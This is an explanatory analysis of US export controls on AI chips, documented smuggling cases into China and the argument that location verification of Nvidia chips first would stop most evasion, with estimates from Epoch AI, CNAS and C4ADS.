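# Nvidia's share of smuggled AI chips and the case for verifying the location of Nvidia chips first

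## AI chip export controls, smuggling routes and the argument for starting with Nvidia

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models. Chinese demand continued, and a smuggling trade grew to meet it. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, and almost every publicly documented smuggling case involves its products. Some people conclude that the US could stop most evasion of its controls by checking the location of exported Nvidia chips alone, and checking other makers' chips later or not at all.

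Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as evasion. Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into a restricted country without the required licence. Export-control evasion is broader and covers any breach of the controls to obtain restricted computing power. Diversion means sending a legally exported chip on to an unauthorized user or country. Chip smuggling usually begins this way, with a sale that looked lawful to the seller.

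### The chips, and how to count them

The same few Nvidia products recur in the court cases. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. The newer Vera Rubin generation was in full production by August 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). American prosecutors describe 400 A100s that reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and Fortune (2026) lists that case alongside foiled attempts to move ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The H20 is a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to fit under American limits, and its legal status has changed more than once since.

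Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, because a B200 does the work of several A100s. By raw speed, an A100 is about a third of an H100-equivalent, an H20 about 0.15 and a B200 a little over two. The research group Epoch AI puts alleged diversions at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A conversion based on speed alone ignores memory. It counts an H200 the same as an H100, although the H200's extra memory makes it better at running large models, and it makes the H20 look less capable than its users find it.

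### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The main threshold is 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The A100 is just above that threshold, and the H100, at about 15,800, is more than three times as high.

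The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if it matched the A100 in both speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced only the interconnect bandwidth and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird (*AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023) thought these chips were so similar to the originals that smuggling would almost disappear if Chinese firms could buy enough of them.

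A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023, required a licence for any chip with too much computing power, whatever its interconnect. Nvidia responded with the H20, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) describes how the new rules also extended the controls to additional countries to deal with circumvention. From November 2023, any buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China also needed a licence, wherever the chips were going. BIS restated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, amid questions about Chinese AI companies operating in places like Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. Because a Chinese company can't legally avoid the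 requirement by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary, one willing to break the rule has a reason to use a front company, a business that buys chips in its own name for a hidden restricted buyer.

US policy then alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 (Fortune, 2025), and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments as a result. Within months, the US government allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. But Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic chips, and Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing Nvidia's accounts to late October, puts H20 revenue under the new licences at only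 about $50 million.

The opening widened in January 2026. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse any licence for a chip as strong as the H200. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names the H200 and a rival product, AMD's MI325X, as examples. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify. The conditions are fairly demanding:

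- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips over a network.

The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for chips already in a third country and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so the rule creates no lawful route into China for a diverted H200.

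Nvidia has also closed the direct channel for now. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the latest quarter and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. Grunewald and Aird listed shrinking legal supply as one factor that makes smuggling more attractive. If they were right, the halt increases demand for smuggled chips.

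Another rule took effect two days after Kress spoke. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including China, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, requires a licence for some remote access, which is the use of chips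 in another country over a network.

### From Nvidia to the buyer

A licence requirement applies at the point of sale, but the final customer often doesn't buy directly from Nvidia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels. Some customers buy from Nvidia, while others buy finished servers, typically containing eight chips, from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Many chips pass through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). The distributors rarely deal with the end customer either, because they sell to many small resellers scattered across the world.

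Billing records do not make up for this. In the quarter it reported in August 2025, Nvidia invoiced $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore, up 80% from a year earlier, and told investors that goods billed there almost always ship elsewhere. It added that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed to Singapore. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders can't use them to tell which country the chips went to.

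US liability weakens along the same chain. Once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens next unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert them. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and BIS guidance says that an exporter may not deliberately avoid finding out. But a front company with tidy paperwork shows few warning signs, especially to a seller two steps away from it.

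The foreign reseller is liable too, because US export controls still apply to chips after they leave the country. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself, but arresting anyone requires an indictment and then an extradition. Even establishing what happened requires company records and perhaps a visit to a warehouse, which usually means getting help from the local government. Grunewald and Aird argue that a distributor who cannot be punished for breaking US law has little reason to obey it. When they wrote, BIS had only one export control officer stationed in Southeast Asia. The administration has since asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the enforcement gap. The firms that US law reaches most easily therefore tend to know the least about where a chip ended up.

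### Two ways to smuggle in bulk

Grunewald and Aird asked in 2023 how someone with Chinese state backing would exploit this chain at scale, and described two routes.

On the first route, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries, each placing small orders with local Nvidia distributors. A shell company that buys about 100 chips a year can pass for an AI start-up, a trading firm or a biotech company. The smugglers then relabel the chips as an uncontrolled product, and a different shell company exports them to a trading firm in China, probably by air. If investigators close one shell company, the smugglers open another. No single distributor or country handles enough volume to raise concern, which is also why a ban on one country would do only limited good.

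In the second route, smugglers set up a few cloud providers that rent space in other companies' data centres and sell a modest amount of computing to customers. Because these businesses are real, they can order thousands of chips directly from Nvidia or a server builder. Each keeps perhaps a fifth of its chips running, so that an inspector finds working machines and paying users, and sends the rest to China under false labels. Grunewald and Aird assumed about two such fronts at a time, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80%. That comes to 12,800 smuggled chips a year, close to their full model's estimate of 14,000 for 2025. The shell-company route came to about 1,500. If the smugglers charged only enough to break even, buying in bulk would add around 3% to the cost of each chip, compared with 25% for small lots. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the cloud-front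 scheme could run for years unnoticed.

The ranges around these estimates were very wide (900 to 210,000 chips for the second route), and the central figures now look too low. After allowing for every factor they could think of, the two authors expected that a deliberate Chinese effort could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025. Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents consists of allegations and covers more than one year, but even a tenth of it would be several times that forecast. The description of the routes has proved more accurate than the estimates. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia.

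Both routes relied on the fact that in 2023 nobody needed a licence to deliver an H100 to a private company in Malaysia or Singapore, provided that the company wasn't secretly Chinese. The law has since partly changed, and a front company must now obtain a licence, find a buyer with an American parent, or move to another country. Moving may not be hard, because the ten countries that Grunewald and Aird thought most likely to serve as stops on the way to China included not only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but also India, Taiwan and the Philippines, which the new requirement does not name.

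### The argument in four premises

When sellers lose track of chips after resale and inspectors are scarce, an obvious remedy is to get evidence from the chip itself. Location verification means confirming that an exported chip is still where it is authorized to be. Avellar and Grunewald favour a version in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. They rate the method as highly effective and low-cost, though it reveals little about a chip in transit or in a warehouse that has not yet been switched on.

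The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would apply such a requirement to controlled chips from every maker. Nvidia-first verification would require it of Nvidia chips before the others, or without them. The case that this would stop most evasion needs four premises:

1. Smuggled AI chips are nearly all Nvidia's.
2. Smuggling makes up most of the evasion of the controls.
3. Location verification would expose Nvidia chips that smugglers had moved.
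4. Smugglers could not easily get round the checks, or switch to another maker's chips.

People usually cite the first premise, and the court cases clearly support it. Grunewald and Aird limited their estimates to Nvidia because its chips were the best on the market for training large models, while Google, the closest competitor, kept its chips in its own data centres rather than selling them. They also warned that enforcement would get harder if there were many suppliers near the cutting edge. That warning bears on the fourth premise, since a smuggler's preference for Nvidia in 2023 is weak evidence of what the same smuggler would buy if Nvidia chips became risky.

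The law has changed in a way that affects the second premise. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from selling remote access to customers in restricted countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad without breaching the controls. Large-scale renting without a licence is now a breach and counts as evasion, so smuggling's share of all evasion may have fallen even if the amount of smuggling has not changed.

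As for the third, exposing a smuggled chip does not get it back. After a failed check, BIS or Nvidia knows that something is wrong, but somebody still has to investigate the buyer, cut off further sales or prosecute. Avellar and Grunewald say that all the methods they examine detect violations but do not enforce anything on their own.

The premises also have to hold together, because their effects multiply. The share of evasion that the policy stops is roughly

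The share of export-control evasion that location checks on Nvidia chips would prevent is the product of four factors: smuggling's share of evasion, Nvidia's share of smuggled computing power, the share of that computing power that the checks stop, and the share of the stopped computing power that smugglers cannot replace by other means.

In a hypothetical case that a supporter might accept, smuggling accounts for 80% of evasion, Nvidia makes 95% of smuggled chips, location checks stop 80% of those chips, and smugglers replace only a quarter of what they lose. Every premise of the argument is then true in the ordinary sense, but the policy prevents only about 46% of evasion (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75). Raising Nvidia's share to 100% would add only two or three percentage points.

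A rule that covers only Nvidia would not become less effective against smuggling if law-abiding AI companies bought from AMD to avoid the checks, because those companies were never going to smuggle chips. Losing them is a common objection to such a rule, and it may hurt Nvidia's sales. The case for starting with Nvidia fails only if smugglers can switch too, and they would need chips that they can get in large quantities and that buyers in China will pay for.

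## Nvidia's share of known smuggled chips

In every public smuggling case where someone has identified the AI chips, they were Nvidia's. Nvidia's share of all smuggled AI chips is less certain, because two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known cases, and most of the people who uncovered the cases were already looking for Nvidia chips.

### The main cases

Most of the large cases have yet to produce a verdict, and the second-largest rests on press reports.

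| Case | Nvidia products | Quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | B200, H100, H200 | $2.5 billion of servers, up to about 80,000 chips | Three people charged, one of whom has pleaded guilty |
| Megaspeed | Mostly Blackwell | About 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | H100 | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |
| Florida | A100, H100, H200 | 400 A100s delivered, other shipments stopped | Federal prosecution |
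| Greg Lui | Nvidia, according to press reports | More than $300 million of servers | Charged |
| Taiwan | B300 | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Nine people charged |

The Super Micro case is the largest. In March 2026, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported, the US Justice Department charged three people linked to the server builder: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 for hidden customers in China. The servers were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to that company. The alleged conspirators then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates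 diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of what the front company bought. Prosecutors trace about $510 million to China between late April and mid-May 2025, Converge Digest reports. The indictment alleges that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion went there. It converts the full sum into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At the same rate, the $510 million would be about 16,000 chips.

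Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a plea agreement of 12 November that covers four counts and requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. The number of chips that arrived is still an allegation, despite Sun's plea.

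Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, is the second-largest smuggling case and the least certain. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The difference of about 50,000, apparently mostly Blackwell chips, is the main reason to suspect that Megaspeed sent chips on to China.

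The gap may have an innocent explanation. The chips may have been in a warehouse, or Megaspeed may have lawfully sold some of them or installed them somewhere Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI lists all 50,000 in its table of allegations, but when it estimates actual smuggling, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. That is a reason to investigate the company, but it is weak evidence about where the chips are.

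The Hao Global case involves far fewer chips, 1,776 H100s, but has a firmer legal basis because a plea deal supports the belief that the chips reached China. Prosecutors in Houston have also described a US warehouse where workers removed Nvidia's markings from goods and applied labels for a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. A customs officer who opened such a box would have had to recognize the hardware without its markings, and a researcher searching shipping records for "Nvidia" would have missed the shipment.

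The Florida prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a Tampa property company, Janford Realtor, as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Janford never completed a property deal. The 400 A100s that reached China are equivalent to only 126 H100s, and the shipments that authorities stopped would have contained newer chips.

Failed purchases are also evidence of what smugglers want. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom US authorities took into custody in March 2026. They allegedly used a group chat to plan purchases of servers with A100, H100 and A800 chips. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which needed a licence for China, and the group supplied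 false paperwork naming buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and the group's later attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. Epoch AI's total excludes these servers because it leaves out attempts known to have failed.

Epoch AI's April 2026 table predates the two newest cases. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer reseller called EarthMade. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports the prosecutors' allegation that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought controlled servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the end users, and re-exported them to China. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024.

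In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. If every server in the case cost that much and held eight chips, $300 million would have bought around 8,500 chips. The chips' maker is less certain in this case than in the others. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the processors as "U.S.-manufactured" GPUs, while Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes them as Nvidia components. EarthMade's website offers Super Micro servers and some Nvidia products, which fits the Law360 description.

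In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), although Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. The group allegedly tried to export 130 servers with B300 chips. Fifty reached China through Indonesia, 16 went there directly, and eight travelled through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. At the usual eight chips per server, about 590 chips reached China. Sales of more than eight such servers required staff to visit the customer, and some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information to evade the controls. The Nvidia employee, a manager, allegedly authorized the release of the chips.

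EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across five American prosecutions over Nvidia equipment. The court records include guilty pleas and judgments, and in one case a judge excluded key evidence. The pending trials matter less for establishing who made the chips, because they mainly test where the servers went and what the accused knew about it. Even if Liaw is acquitted, the servers in his case contained Nvidia chips. The purchase orders list the chip model, and neither side gains much by misstating it.

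### Chinese tenders, trade records and online listings

Prosecutors choose their cases, so evidence from other sources is useful. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS reviewed procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products, and the sellers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorized.

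The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had published a tender and not yet awarded the contract. The health science centre of Peking University ordered a Huawei server and Nvidia networking equipment, which connects chips to each other, but no Nvidia processors.

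The 56 chips are good evidence that Chinese institutions still want Nvidia products, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until October 2022 and the A800 for another year, so a reseller who supplied either model in 2025 may have been selling old stock that had entered the country lawfully. That explanation is less likely for an H200 or a B200, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell in China when it launched them.

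C4ADS also used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to what Lui allegedly paid for a single server. Together the contracts and the shipments come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value of the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, which would exclude any that smugglers had relabeled, and it expects that the true volume is much higher.

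C4ADS's findings add little evidence about other makers. C4ADS describes the contract study as a search for restricted US-designed chips, and all 56 that it counted were Nvidia's. But the investigation as a whole set out to map how Nvidia chips reach China, so it was more likely to find Nvidia's chips than other makers'.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces for export-controlled chips and found 132 domestic listings, according to its 2025 report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. In total, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

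CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same batch, and a broker can advertise chips he hopes to obtain once somebody orders them. Even false offers give some evidence of Nvidia's share, because someone who invents stock will invent the kind that customers ask for, and these listings were for Nvidia H100s.

Newspaper reporters found a similar market. According to Epoch AI's summary, a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation counted more than 70 distributors, and a New York Times investigation a month later found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. The Financial Times put sales between April and July 2025 at over $1 billion and reported that the B200 was both the most sought-after chip and the easiest to find. These reports are about Nvidia chips, so like C4ADS's work, they give only limited information about whether a buyer who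 asked for an AMD chip could have found one.

### Possible exceptions: AMD, Intel and Google

AMD is the most likely source of an exception, because it sells controlled AI accelerators to outside customers. Several reports connect AMD with diversion, but none establishes that anyone smuggled an AMD accelerator into China.

The best-known lead is Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025), which reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the server business told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, "which include chips from Nvidia" and AMD. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) repeats this in similar words.

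The phrase could mean that investigators tracked AMD servers, or it could simply describe what Dell and Super Micro sell. Even if investigators did track AMD servers, a tracker shows only that somebody was suspicious of a shipment, and Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had used trackers. The report is a reason to keep looking for a case of smuggled AMD chips, but it doesn't establish one.

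In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported more than 1,000 advanced Dell servers to Russia, with AI chips from either Nvidia or AMD. Smuggling to Russia involves different front companies, so the case does not belong in a count of smuggling to China. If every server held eight AMD chips, that would be over 8,000 chips, and adding them to Epoch AI's table would lower Nvidia's share by roughly four percentage points.

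Malaysian customs seizures are harder to dismiss because nobody has said which company made the chips. On 15 October 2026, officers at the country's main airport intercepted 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shippers had declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when officials seized 72 servers. The customs director would not disclose the chips' origin or final destination. The October servers averaged about $400,000 each, which suggests recent hardware but does not identify the maker.

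Other kinds of AMD products do leak into China. Shilov (2026), in *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*, reports on export-controlled AMD chips that combine programmable circuits with radio hardware and are useful in radar. A crowdfunding project in China had allegedly received a quote of $1,000 for a part that normally costs $36,000, and AMD blamed diversion. These chips are not AI accelerators, and location checks designed for data-centre processors would not cover them. But the episode suggests that AMD's sales channels are not obviously tighter than Nvidia's, so if AMD accelerators are absent from the smuggling cases, good security at AMD is probably not the reason.

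Another lead concerns IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker. The US put it on the Entity List in March 2025, so American exporters need a licence to supply it. EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026) describes a Hunterbrook Media investigation that found at least six newer versions of AMD firmware (the low-level software that makes hardware run) in server updates IEIT published after the listing. The firmware raises the question of who supplied IEIT with restricted technology and may point to a breach of the controls, but it doesn't mean anyone shipped AI chips.

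No case described here involves an AI accelerator from Intel or Google. Gerut reports that Intel and AMD both appear in a Texas lawsuit over American components in Russian missiles and drones, but those components are ordinary chips. Google's absence in the early years is explained by the fact that it did not sell its chips then, so a shell company could not order one.

### How much twelve cases can prove

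Epoch AI's table lists 12 alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, which together make up 89% of the computing power. The third-largest case, involving a Singapore company called Aperia, accounts for about 10,000.

The table lists Nvidia chip models for nine of the twelve cases. In the other three, Epoch AI counts each chip as exactly one H100-equivalent, which implies that they are H100s. CNAS confirms this for one of the three, an order of 2,400 chips worth $120 million. If the table is right, Nvidia's share is 100%, whether measured by cases or by H100-equivalents. The share is the same without the two largest cases, which leaves ten cases and nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents.

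Although all 12 cases involved Nvidia chips, a fair number of other smuggling cases could involve another maker. Suppose that the 12 were a random sample of all smuggling cases, and that a share *p* of all cases involved another maker. The chance of drawing 12 Nvidia cases would then be (1 − *p*)¹². This chance is 28% if *p* is 10%, and it falls to 5% if *p* is about 22%. By the conventional 95% standard, the 12 cases therefore rule out a non-Nvidia share above about 22% of cases, but they can't rule out a lower share.

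The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and at least two of them probably aren't. Epoch AI lists Aperia at $250 million and a man named Li Ming at $140 million, which add up to exactly the $390 million that CNAS gives for a single Singapore investigation with three suspects. Treating them as one case leaves 11 cases and raises the limit to 24%. Adding the Taiwanese case and Lui's lowers it to about 21%, so none of these adjustments changes it much.

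The larger problem is that the 22% limit is for the share of cases, while the argument for verifying Nvidia chips first is about computing power. One very large AMD operation would matter more than twenty small ones. Two Nvidia cases make up almost all the computing power in the table, so the evidence about large operations is close to a sample of two, for which the same formula gives a limit of 78%.

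However, only a large discovery of other makers' chips would make much difference. Nvidia's share of the known computing power would fall to 95% if somebody uncovered about 15,000 H100-equivalents of other makers' chips, which would be the third-largest case in the table. For the share to fall to 90%, they would need to find more than 31,000, which is more than all ten smaller cases combined.

### Where the cases came from

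The known cases are not a random sample, because Epoch AI built its table from indictments and investigative journalism. Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected, and there are several reasons why people would notice Nvidia chips more readily than others.

Reporters and researchers looked specifically for Nvidia chips. The Information's 2024 investigation, which CNAS cites, had Nvidia in its headline, and C4ADS restricted most of its work to Nvidia products. This was a sensible use of limited time, since Nvidia's chips are widely known to be in demand. But a journalist who poses as a customer and asks a Shenzhen broker for H100s will not learn whether the broker also has AMD's MI300Xs.

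Nvidia also produces evidence about its own chips. The Megaspeed discrepancy came to light because Nvidia had taken an inventory that could be compared with the import records. One order in Epoch AI's table, for $120 million of servers, was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, and a company spokesperson told Gerut that Nvidia's due diligence had led to prosecutions. Super Micro has likewise said that its cooperation led to the arrest of two former employees in Taiwan. If another chipmaker's customers were missing 50,000 chips, outsiders would learn of it only if someone made the same comparison.

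One discovery can also lead to others. Epoch AI points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also learn about earlier shipments. This helps in estimating quantities, but it means that a first case involving one maker's chips tends to lead to more cases involving the same maker. Super Micro servers appear in the American indictment, in the Taiwanese one and repeatedly in the Financial Times report on the Chinese black market. Some of the machines that reporters saw on sale may even have been covered by one of the indictments.

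If this bias made a case with another maker's chips half as likely to come to light as an Nvidia case, the statistical upper limit on the non-Nvidia share of cases would rise from 22% to 36%. If it were a fifth as likely, the limit would be 59%. These are upper limits, not estimates, and nobody knows the real ratio of detection rates. But if investigators have been looking mainly for Nvidia chips, the count of cases is not enough on its own to support the premise.

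The best correction would be evidence from people who were not looking for a particular maker's chips. Customs seizures come close, because officers at Kuala Lumpur airport check for missing permits and false declarations and have no reason to look for one maker's chips. Malaysia has seized 102 servers in the two operations its officials described. If it published the chips' makers, that would be better evidence of Nvidia's share than another investigation of Nvidia resellers. CNAS's marketplace search is the nearest substitute, since it covered controlled chips in general.

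Even with these weaknesses, the premise is probably right for the period that the cases cover. Nvidia dominates the legal market, so a smuggler who picked chips at random would get mostly Nvidia products, and buyers' preference for them raises the share further. American prosecutors would also have a strong incentive to publicize a large AMD case. If the true share was below 90%, smugglers moved more than 31,000 H100-equivalents of other makers' chips, in addition to the chips in Epoch AI's table, without a single confirmed case becoming public. That is possible but would be surprising, though less so for a few thousand AMD accelerators.

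A moderate error in Nvidia's share would not undermine the case for verifying Nvidia chips first either. In the earlier hypothetical case, lowering Nvidia's share of smuggled computing power from 95% to 80% would reduce the evasion that location checks prevent from about 46% to 38%. Smuggling's share of evasion matters more because it is much less certain. If that share were 50% instead of 80%, and Nvidia's stayed at 95%, the checks would prevent less than 30% of evasion.

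## How much is smuggled, and other ways round the controls

Smuggling's share of evasion depends on how much computing power smugglers have moved into China and how much Chinese companies have obtained by breaching the controls in other ways. Several groups have estimated the smuggled amount. Nobody has published a single figure for the other breaches, and their size depends on what was illegal at the time.

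### How Epoch AI built its estimate

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI, which gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's computing power.

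Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain outside China and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore built two models to estimate the number of smuggled chips. The diversion model estimates how many chips leave the supply chain, and the resale model estimates how many are on sale in China. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to produce a range of totals.

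The diversion model starts from the 12 alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI first reduces this figure because some of the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips may never have reached China. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, and divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of diverted computing power that journalists or prosecutors have found. The median detection rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%).

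Middle values for the inputs give a total fairly close to the model's median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Three quarters of Super Micro's 141,000, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the remaining 30,000 come to about 191,000. An accuracy of 80% reduces this to 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. With a detection rate of 10% the same calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80% it gives 190,000. The detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly all of the model's 90% interval, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

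Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate on the rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. The comparison is reasonable but may overstate how much chip smuggling is detected. Tax authorities receive a return from most of the people they are trying to catch, whereas BIS had no register of who owned exported chips when Grunewald and Aird recommended creating one in 2023.

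Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, and uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because there was less reporting. It assumes a typical vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US had stopped sales of the H20 and a single reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips.

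Reporters can find dealers in smuggled chips fairly easily, since selling the chips is not illegal within China and dealers need to advertise. In the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for 2024, about 75 dealers sell about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI scales this figure up, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. Over the whole period, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

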